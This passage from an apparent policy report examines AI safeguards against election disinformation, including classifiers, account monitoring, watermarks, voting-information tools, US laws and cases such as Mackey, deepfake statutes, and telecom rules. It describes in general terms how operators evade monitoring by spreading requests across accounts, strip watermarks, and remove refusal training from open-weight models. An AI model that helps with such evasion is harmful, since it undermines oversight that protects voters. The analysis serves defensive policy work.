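A classifier is a separate program that reads a request or reply and estimates whether it breaks a rule. It can catch a false claim that a user has got the main model to write. But it has little more information than the model, so a harmless-looking request, such as one for a profile of a retired bus driver, will probably get past both.

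A classifier can also be very accurate and still be wrong about nearly everything it flags. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 requests is malicious, and that a classifier catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Out of 10 million requests:

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 99 |
| Honest | 9,999,900 | 99,999 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 100,098 |

Only 99 of the 100,098 flags are correct, or about 1 in 1,000. If an employee needed one minute to check each flag, finding each malicious request would take about 17 hours. If the company blocked all flagged requests automatically, it would block about 1,000 legitimate requests for each malicious one.

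Reducing false alarms would help much more than catching more of the malicious requests, since only one of those is left to catch. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.01% of honest requests instead of 1%, about 1 flag in 11 would be correct.

Companies accept many false alarms when the possible harm is great enough. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes classifiers for subjects such as cybersecurity that hand suspicious requests to a less capable model. Anthropic set them cautiously, knowing they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Two months later, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an update reduced biology-related interventions by about 85% so that the more capable model could answer more people's everyday health questions.

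That much interference would be hard to justify for elections, where one bad reply can at worst produce a misleading text rather than a biological weapon. In its account of its election safeguards, Anthropic describes classifiers mainly as a way to find possible violations for its staff to handle, without disrupting ordinary conversations.

### Patterns across accounts

The same classifier is far more useful if a company counts flags per account. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 500,000 accounts that make 20 requests each, and five of these accounts make all 100 malicious requests. If the company investigates only accounts with at least five flags, it will almost certainly find all five malicious accounts. If false alarms are independent, an honest account has only about a 1-in-730,000 chance of reaching five flags, so the company will investigate fewer than one honest account on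 average. Nearly nine in ten investigations will be justified, compared with 1 in 1,000 when staff check each flag separately.

False alarms aren't independent, because a fact-checker or a teacher preparing a lesson on election hoaxes may set off the classifier repeatedly. A person therefore has to review the account before the company closes it. In 2024, Anthropic usually warned users first and suspended accounts only in extreme cases, after careful human review.

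An operator can also evade the count by making one malicious request from each of 100 accounts. Investigators then need evidence that the accounts are connected, such as nearly identical instructions, the same payment details or activity at the same hours. This is one reason OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have teams that investigate coordinated abuse. Google says its team tracks more than 270 targeted or government-backed groups of attackers on any given day. However, Bernard noted in June that Google's recent bulletin on influence operations didn't mention any that used its generative AI.

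Monitoring works best against large, long-running operations, because they leave a pattern. It would probably have missed Burkman and Wohl, who needed only one script. It is also slow. The Russian and Iranian operations had already reached the public when OpenAI announced its bans in October 2026.

A banned operator can open new accounts or go to another company. Customers can also use some models through other companies' cloud services. Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) describes working with Amazon and Google to detect misuse of Claude on their cloud services.

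### Voting information and the cost of refusing

Other safeguards direct voters to official information. In August 2024, the chief election officials of five states complained to Elon Musk that, after President Biden left the race, Grok had given false information about ballot deadlines. They asked him to have Grok send people with election questions to CanIVote.org, a site run by the national association of state election officials. According to Fortune (2024), Grok then began to recommend a federal site, Vote.gov, before answering such questions.

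Google took a stricter approach that year. Tom's Guide's *Google just made a major change to its AI search engine* reports that the company stopped its AI products from answering questions about elections, because AI can make mistakes. A model that never answers can't give a voter the wrong date, but it also can't correct a wrong date or tell a voter whether a threatening text she received is true.

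Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, cite an estimate that up to 13% of eligible voters used conversational AI during the 2024 British election. In Anthropic's September tests, Fable 5 in the Claude app refused 0.67% of legitimate election requests, the highest rate of the models tested. At that rate, a million voters making one such request each would get about 6,700 refusals.

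By 2026, companies had mostly stopped avoiding election questions and were trying to give their chatbots better information. Bernard found in June that Gemini and Google's AI Mode were answering them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now rely on Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles voting rules and deadlines. Google and OpenAI put its data into their products, while Anthropic shows a banner that links to the nonprofit's TurboVote site.

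This division of labour is sensible because models are better at explaining clear information than at handling missing or contradictory information. Peters and colleagues gave three models documents about political parties' positions and scored how faithfully, impartially and cautiously the models presented the material. In the German part of the test, the average score was 97% with clear evidence, 86% when the relevant passage was missing and 80% when passages contradicted each other. The test covered party positions rather than voting rules, but both change from one election to the next, and a model may have learned an old version.

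Under the new approach, if Democracy Works makes a mistake, three of the largest AI companies may repeat it. OpenAI did not announce that its version was live in the United States until 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue tested ChatGPT's underlying model in June, so its findings don't show whether the new data prevents mistakes.

Anthropic also relies on web searches to keep answers current. In tests with over 600 prompts about the midterms, Opus 4.7 searched the web 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95% of the time. Otherwise, they answered from training data that might be months old. Anthropic measured only whether the models searched, not whether the answers were right.

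These measures help only people who ask a chatbot about voting. A voter who believes a false text message about a new polling place has no reason to check it with one.

### Marking generated content

If a fake image gets out, a hidden mark may help people identify it. OpenAI marks its images in two ways. C2PA metadata is a signed record, attached to the file, of where it came from. SynthID, a watermark developed by Google, is an invisible pattern in the image itself. The metadata can carry more information, but the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. OpenAI also offers a public tool that checks for both. According to Bernard, OpenAI acknowledges on the tool's help page that people can remove the marks.

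Watermarks are much less useful for text, and most of the false claims in tests of language models have been text. Google says it also applies its SynthID watermark to text, but the checking features it describes for ordinary users cover only images, video and audio. A text watermark typically works by making a model slightly favour certain words, which a detector then counts. A 45-word message contains few words to count, and an operator can have another model reword it.

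A mark also doesn't show whether the content is true. An election office can use AI to design an accurate poster, and a person can type the wrong date without any AI. The lack of a mark is even weaker evidence, because real photographs, files whose marks have been stripped and images from generators that don't add marks all lack one.

Since October 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT has used a cartoon style to visibly mark images that show election interference or might discourage voting. This is one of the few technical safeguards designed specifically for content that discourages voting. The style remains if someone deletes the file's metadata, and few people would mistake a cartoon of a raid on a polling place for evidence. But someone could upload the cartoon to another company's tool and ask for a realistic version, much as the Brennan Center's researchers used Gemini to turn ordinary mail generated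 by Runway into ballots.

### What open-weight models escape

Most of these safeguards depend on the company running the model. The table compares a company's own app, a direct connection for programmers, and an open-weight model on an operator's computer:

| Safeguard | Company's app | Direct connection | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Company can enforce it | Company can enforce it | Developer can't see violations |
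| Refusal training | Yes | Yes | Until the user removes it |
| System prompt | Written by the company | Written by the customer | Written by the operator |
| Classifiers and account monitoring | Yes | Yes | None |
| Official voting information | Often | Only if the customer adds it | Only if the operator adds it |
| Marks on generated content | Often on images | Often on images | Operator can leave them out |

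Safeguards on hosted models can do little to stop someone from writing a short false text about a polling place. That doesn't take an advanced model, and several small models in the DisElect test rarely refused to do it. Safeguards matter more for tasks where the best models have a large advantage, such as running a campaign with little human help.

Company safeguards also matter because many people choose convenient tools. The operations that OpenAI banned used ChatGPT even for routine progress reports, which an open-weight model could have written. This evidence is one-sided, though, since OpenAI can't catch people who never use its products.

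Someone who runs a private model still has to send the messages it writes. Phone companies and social media platforms can block those messages regardless of which model wrote them.

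## Laws, phone networks and election officials

Federal and state laws forbid threats against voters, some false statements about how to vote, and certain uses of the telephone, but no American law forbids lying to voters in general. Most of these laws apply equally whether a person or a language model wrote the message.

### Which laws reach which claims

The main federal law against threats is section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act of 1965. It forbids anyone, including private citizens, to intimidate, threaten or coerce people for voting, and it also forbids attempts. Voters can sue under it, as they did after the Burkman and Wohl call and the fake Biden call. A separate criminal statute allows up to a year in prison for intimidating someone in order to interfere with their vote for a federal office.

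Laws against voter intimidation can cover made-up legal risks of voting, but a wrong election date doesn't usually intimidate anyone. Some states have laws on false claims about registration or the time, place and manner of elections. The Brennan Center names Kansas, Minnesota and Virginia as examples.

| Kind of claim | Law most likely to reach it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Invented legal risk | Voting Rights Act, state intimidation laws | The sender may say it was only a warning |
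| Identity-theft or data-exposure fear | The same laws, if the claim works as a threat | A story about hackers may not count as intimidation |
| Procedural falsehood | State laws on deceptive practices | Proving that the sender knew it was false and meant to stop people voting |
| Fraud accusation | Defamation law, if it names a person or company | Most such accusations are protected political speech |

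The boundaries are unclear. For example, the court in New Hampshire applied the Voting Rights Act to a false claim about procedure, because the call implied that people who voted in the primary would lose their vote in November.

Intent is often the hardest thing to prove. According to the Brennan Center, some deceptive campaigns have escaped punishment because intent was hard to prove or the message was ambiguous. Someone who posts that one party votes on Tuesday and the other on Wednesday can say they were repeating an old joke. Because these laws require intent, they generally don't cover a chatbot that gives an outdated deadline by mistake.

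### Why a false date is easier to ban than a fraud accusation

The First Amendment protects many lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won military medals, and rejected the idea that a statement loses protection merely because it is false. The government can still punish lies that cause certain recognised harms, such as fraud and perjury.

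A false election date is close to those exceptions. Anyone can check it against the official calendar, it expresses no political opinion, and a person who believes it may lose their vote. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court wrote in a footnote that it did not doubt states' power to prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. That case was about political clothing at polling places, so the footnote isn't a binding ruling. But in 2024 Michigan's Supreme Court made a similar distinction in the Burkman and Wohl prosecution. It held that when the alleged crime consists only of otherwise protected speech, the state's law covers intentional falsehoods about voting requirements or procedures that are meant to deter or influence a vote.

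A false claim about legal risk can also be easy to check, such as the claim that the police use mail-ballot records to find people. Rumours that immigration officers will visit polling places are harder to check, because officials in 2026 would not rule out all such visits. A prosecutor would therefore struggle to prove that "officers might come" was a lie.

Fraud accusations are different because they criticise how the government runs elections, and the officials who would enforce a ban might be the ones accused. Some are also true. In 2019 North Carolina ordered a new election for a seat in Congress after investigators found that an operative working for the Republican candidate had tampered with absentee ballots. A law against undermining confidence in elections could have silenced the first people to complain.

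Defamation law still applies when an accusation names someone. Fox News paid the voting machine company Dominion $787.5 million in 2023 to settle a lawsuit over false claims about the 2020 election. The settlement compensated Dominion but not any voters who had stayed home because of the claims.

### The prosecution of Douglass Mackey

Douglass Mackey, the influencer who shared the fake "Vote from Home" advertisement, was the defendant in the best-known federal prosecution for a false claim about voting procedure. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, set out the facts in *United States v. Mackey* (2025).

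Mackey posted on Twitter as "Ricky Vaughn" and had 51,000 followers by September 2016. On 1 November, a week before the presidential election, he posted an image that told Hillary Clinton's supporters they could vote by texting "Hillary" to a five-digit number. Shortly after midnight he posted a similar one in Spanish, and later that day he shared a third from another account.

About 5,000 people texted the number. Some may have been journalists or curious readers who did not believe the claim, and prosecutors presented no evidence that Mackey's posts had tricked anyone out of voting.

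In January 2021, prosecutors charged Mackey under section 241 of the federal criminal code. This law, passed after the Civil War, makes it a crime for two or more people to conspire to "injure, oppress, threaten, or intimidate" anyone in the exercise of their rights. Both sides agreed that Mackey would not have broken it by posting the images on his own, so the government had to prove that he had agreed with others to post them.

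Its main evidence came from private Twitter groups, especially one called the War Room. On 29 and 30 October, members discussed how to make the vote-by-text story believable without also fooling Donald Trump's supporters. One of them, known as Microchip, pleaded guilty and testified that there had been "kind of like a silent agreement". Mackey belonged to the War Room at the time but said he had not seen those messages and had found his images on 4chan, a public message board.

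The jurors told the judge more than once that they had not reached a unanimous decision, but they convicted Mackey on 31 March 2023. The judge sentenced him to seven months in prison. In July 2025 the appeals court reversed the conviction and ordered an acquittal, concluding that no reasonable jury could have found beyond reasonable doubt that he had joined a conspiracy. Only 12 messages in the War Room, a group that received over 600 a day, concerned the scheme, and Mackey had posted nothing there in the two weeks before his tweets.

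The reversal did not make such posts legal. The Second Circuit merely assumed that section 241 covers this kind of deception. Critics of the prosecution had argued that the First Amendment protects it, but the court didn't rule on that question. The Washington Times (2025) quotes a Harvard Law Review article that called the precedent "a dangerous one" for free speech online.

The conspiracy requirement matters more now that one person can do the work of several. Someone working alone who uses a language model to write posts for 1,000 fake accounts has not conspired with anyone, so section 241 would not apply, however many voters the posts deceived. Aspen Digital advises news media and civil society groups to stress that intentionally misrepresenting voting rules is a felony, but that oversimplifies federal law after the Mackey ruling.

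### The bill in Congress

The Deceptive Practices and Voter Intimidation Prevention Act would close much of this gap. According to the Brennan Center, the bill would prohibit knowingly spreading false claims about when, how and where to vote, with intent to prevent or deter voting, in the 60 days before a federal election. A violation would not require a conspiracy. The House of Representatives passed an early version in 2007, but no version has become law.

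The 60-day limit makes the bill easier to defend against free-speech objections, but it would exclude some early campaigns. Burkman and Wohl's first calls went out 69 days before the 2020 election, when many people were already deciding whether to vote by mail.

The bill would also require proof that the sender knew the claim was false. An operator whose model writes 100,000 different messages may never have read most of them. The Brennan Center therefore suggests that, for people who develop AI tools to deceive voters, it should be enough to prove they knew the tool was designed to produce false claims. This standard would cover someone who trains an open-weight model to invent voting rules, but probably not the company that released the original model for general use.

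### California's deepfake laws

California passed two laws against deceptive election media in September 2024, and a trial court struck down both. AB 2839 let anyone who received such material sue the people who distributed it, and AB 2655 required large platforms to deal with it. Christopher Kohls, who had posted a parody video with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued within minutes of the governor's signature.

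In August 2025, Judge John Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2839 in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). Because the law singled out speech by its content, it had to pass strict scrutiny, meaning it had to serve a compelling interest in the least restrictive way. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections and mentioned the fake Biden call as an example of the danger. But he found that the law restricted far too much speech.

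One part of AB 2839 covered fake media about voting machines, ballots and election officials that was likely to "undermine confidence" in an election result. The law allowed equally fake media that increased confidence. Mendez ruled that this discriminated by viewpoint, which is one of the most serious First Amendment problems a law can have. A ban on fraud accusations would almost inevitably have the same problem.

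He also suggested narrower laws that might be acceptable. One would cover false speech that actually causes coercion, intimidation or interference with voting. Another would cover provably false statements about the "time, date, place, or manner of voting". These suggestions don't bind other courts, but the kinds of speech they cover come close to invented legal risks and procedural falsehoods. The requirement of actual harm could still be a serious obstacle, because in both robocall cases it was much easier to prove what the callers attempted than how many people stayed home.

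AB 2839 would have done little against text messages even if it had survived, because it covered only audio and visual media.

Mendez also thought California had not shown that fact-checking would fail. The plaintiffs' expert had pointed to Grok and to Community Notes, the corrections users write on X. This argument is reasonable for public posts, but nobody can attach a Community Note to a phone call or a private text. Grok also generated 100 prompts for fake election evidence in the Brennan Center's tests.

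AB 2655 failed for another reason. In its *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California found that the law conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. California agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against such services, so the court didn't decide whether AB 2655 violated free speech. The state has appealed, and the plaintiffs filed their answer in March 2026, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

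In a similar dispute just before the 2026 midterms, Judge Susan Watters stopped Montana from enforcing its AI advertising law against one political committee and the former legislator who coordinates its adverts, as Lutey (2026) reports in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*. Like much of California's AB 2839, the law concerns adverts that misrepresent candidates. Ambarian (2026), in *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*, describes it as a disclosure requirement. Lawmakers who want to protect voters from false instructions need a different kind of law, which might also be more likely to survive a court challenge.

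### Labels on AI content

California's AI Transparency Act, in force since August 2026, requires disclosure but doesn't ban anything. Companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users must put a hidden label in the images, video and audio they produce, and offer a free tool to detect it. Ahmed found that most chatbots don't check for these labels.

The Act does not cover text. An image file can contain a label, but a text message is only characters, which anyone can copy without a label. The law may therefore help to expose a fake photograph of a raid on a polling place, but it does not apply to a message falsely saying that the polling place has moved.

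Hidden labels are probably easier to defend in court than visible ones, because a label the audience can't see doesn't spoil a parody. AB 2839 allowed parody only with a disclaimer, and Mendez objected that this would "kill the joke".

### Europe and Canada

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and taking effect in stages, requires providers to mark AI-generated output, including text, in a form that machines can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. People who publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These rules are broader than California's law, but a 45-word message is still very hard to mark, and an operator who is lying about the election date won't disclose that AI wrote it.

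A separate EU regulation on political advertising, in full effect since October 2025, requires political adverts to carry labels showing who sponsored them and whether they target particular groups. It also bans online targeting based on profiles of sensitive characteristics such as ethnic origin or political opinions. The ban would make it harder to buy adverts that threaten one ethnic group. The regulation has also hurt honest campaigns, since Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. It doesn't apply to unpaid posts from fake accounts.

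Canada concentrated on phone calls after the false polling-place calls of 2011. A court convicted Michael Sona, a Conservative campaign worker, over calls that sent voters in Guelph to the wrong polling place, and sentenced him to nine months in prison in 2014. The offence was wilfully preventing people from voting, or trying to. Prosecutors did not need to show how many people had missed the vote. They also did not need to prove a conspiracy, which prosecutors in Mackey's case did.

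Canada created a Voter Contact Registry. Companies that call voters during a federal election, and the groups that hire them, must register with the telecoms regulator and keep copies of their scripts and recordings. The registry can't stop someone who ignores it, but it gives investigators a list of legitimate callers and makes it riskier for an established company to accept a suspicious client.

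### Calls and bulk texts

The United States regulates political calls mainly through the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. According to the FCC's *Political Campaign Robocalls and Robotexts Rules*, robocalls to mobile phones generally require the recipient's prior consent, but home landlines can receive up to three political robocalls in any 30 days without it. The Brennan Center notes that people over 65 are more likely than others to have a landline, and that voters can easily give consent without realising it.

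On 8 February 2024, 18 days after the fake Biden call, the FCC announced in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers* (2024) that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act's restrictions cover AI-generated voices. The legal news site JD Supra explains that the decision only confirmed that existing rules apply, so a caller with consent can still use an AI voice. News reports often made the decision sound like a ban.

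The ruling made more difference to conversations with a model than to recordings, because the Act already covered prerecorded messages in any voice. A model that answers a voter's questions over the phone generates its speech during the call, so without the ruling its operator could have argued that the call involved no recording.

These rules are weakest for text messages, which are also where a language model is most useful. The consent rule for texts applies to automatic dialling systems, which the Supreme Court defined narrowly in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) as equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. Software that texts a list of registered voters usually falls outside that definition.

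In July 2026 a federal appeals court also ruled that texts are not "telephone calls" in the part of the law that lets people sue over do-not-call violations. Political messages are exempt from the do-not-call list, so the ruling hardly affects them. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2026) links the ruling to a 2025 Supreme Court decision, since which trial courts in civil cases no longer have to accept the FCC's reading of the law. A court could therefore also reject the FCC's ruling on AI voices, though none is known to have done so.

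Since 2021, large phone companies have had to attach a digital signature to calls on internet-based networks. The signature includes a rating of how sure the company is that the caller has the right to use the number displayed. The rating is reliable only if the company checks this. Lingo Telecom gave Kramer's calls the highest rating, although they displayed someone else's number.

American carriers require businesses and campaigns that send bulk texts from ordinary ten-digit numbers to register who they are and what they plan to send. Political senders usually need extra verification. Registration is a better defence against AI-written texts than a filter that looks for identical messages, because a model can reword a message 100,000 times without changing the sender's registration.

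Registered senders can lie about what they plan to send, and criminals can avoid registration by using racks of ordinary SIM cards. In September 2025 the US Secret Service seized more than 100,000 such cards around New York. Registration also takes time and money, which is a bigger burden for a small group that wants to remind its neighbours to vote than for a national campaign.

### Removal by platforms

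A platform can remove a false post without proving anyone's intent, but it has to recognise the problem quickly. A user reported Mackey's first image within an hour, but Twitter initially decided it didn't break the rules. After news organisations covered the story, Twitter reversed its decision and suspended him on 2 November. He soon returned with a new account.

Aspen Digital warns that local false claims may not spread widely enough to trigger the systems platforms use to find viral posts. It recommends direct channels for election officials to report false claims about voting rules. Officials could also use such a channel to pressure platforms to delete criticism. Limiting it to claims about dates, places and voting requirements would reduce that risk, since officials can link to the rule that proves a post wrong.

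The government can't easily force platforms to remove posts or to keep them up. According to Masnick (2026), the Supreme Court's 2024 decision on social media laws in Florida and Texas treated content moderation as protected by the First Amendment. Removal therefore depends mostly on company policy.

### Warnings and corrections

Election officials can also tell voters the truth directly. The most relevant evidence is from *Do Perceptions of Ballot Secrecy Influence Turnout?* (2013), a field experiment by Alan Gerber, Gregory Huber and colleagues. Before the 2010 general election, they mailed registered voters in Connecticut information about how the law keeps ballots secret. Turnout rose by more than 3 percentage points, or about 20%, among people with no record of having voted. There was no apparent effect on people who had voted before.

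That was a larger increase than an ordinary reminder to vote produces in this group, so the reassurance itself probably mattered. The result suggests that some people stay home because of unfounded fears about voting and accurate information can bring some of them to the polls. But nobody had just sent the recipients a false threat, so the experiment doesn't show how well a letter would counter a recent one.

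Advance warnings about specific rumours can do harm, because most of the people who get them would never have heard the rumour. In an invented example, a false text reaches 5,000 of a county's 500,000 voters and would keep 2% of them, or 100 people, at home. A warning to the whole county halves the damage and saves 50 votes, but if it frightens one voter in 5,000 into staying at home, it loses 100. This risk is a reason for officials to follow the Connecticut approach and explain how voting works without describing each threat in detail. Warnings about particular rumours make more sense once the rumours are spreading.

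Corrections generally reduce false beliefs. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom for *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021). On a five-point scale, the fact-checks reduced belief in false claims by 0.59 points on average, while the false claims had raised it by less than 0.07. The experiment by Berlinski and colleagues suggests that fraud accusations may be harder to correct.

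A threat can also keep someone from voting after a correction that most people would call successful. The voter in the earlier example feared a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $10,000, and voting is otherwise worth $5 to her. She will vote only if the correction convinces her that the chance is below 1 in 2,000, so halving her estimate is not quite enough.

A correction's speed and reach matter at least as much as its wording, and the Mackey case offers an unusually good example of both. The Clinton campaign contacted the company behind its texting software on 29 October 2016, three days before Mackey's first post, because similar images were already circulating. By 2 November, the company that controlled the number had set up an automatic reply saying that the advertisement did not come from the campaign. According to the Second Circuit, about 98% of the people who texted the number received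 the reply.

Officials will usually have to guess who saw a false message, because most such messages don't direct victims to a number that an honest company controls. Aspen Digital recommends that officials agree in advance how to alert local news and community leaders, and that they put a .gov link in every official text. Only government bodies can register .gov addresses, so voters can check the link, though they may not notice if an operator uses a lookalike.

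Aspen Digital also recommends working with people whom voters already trust, such as religious leaders, veterans and members of language minorities, but it provides no measurements of how well this works. The idea is most plausible for communities that distrust the authorities, because a denial from the police won't reassure someone who is afraid of the police. These trusted people need accurate information, preferably in their community's language, and they can't rely on chatbots for it, as the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's tests in Spanish showed.
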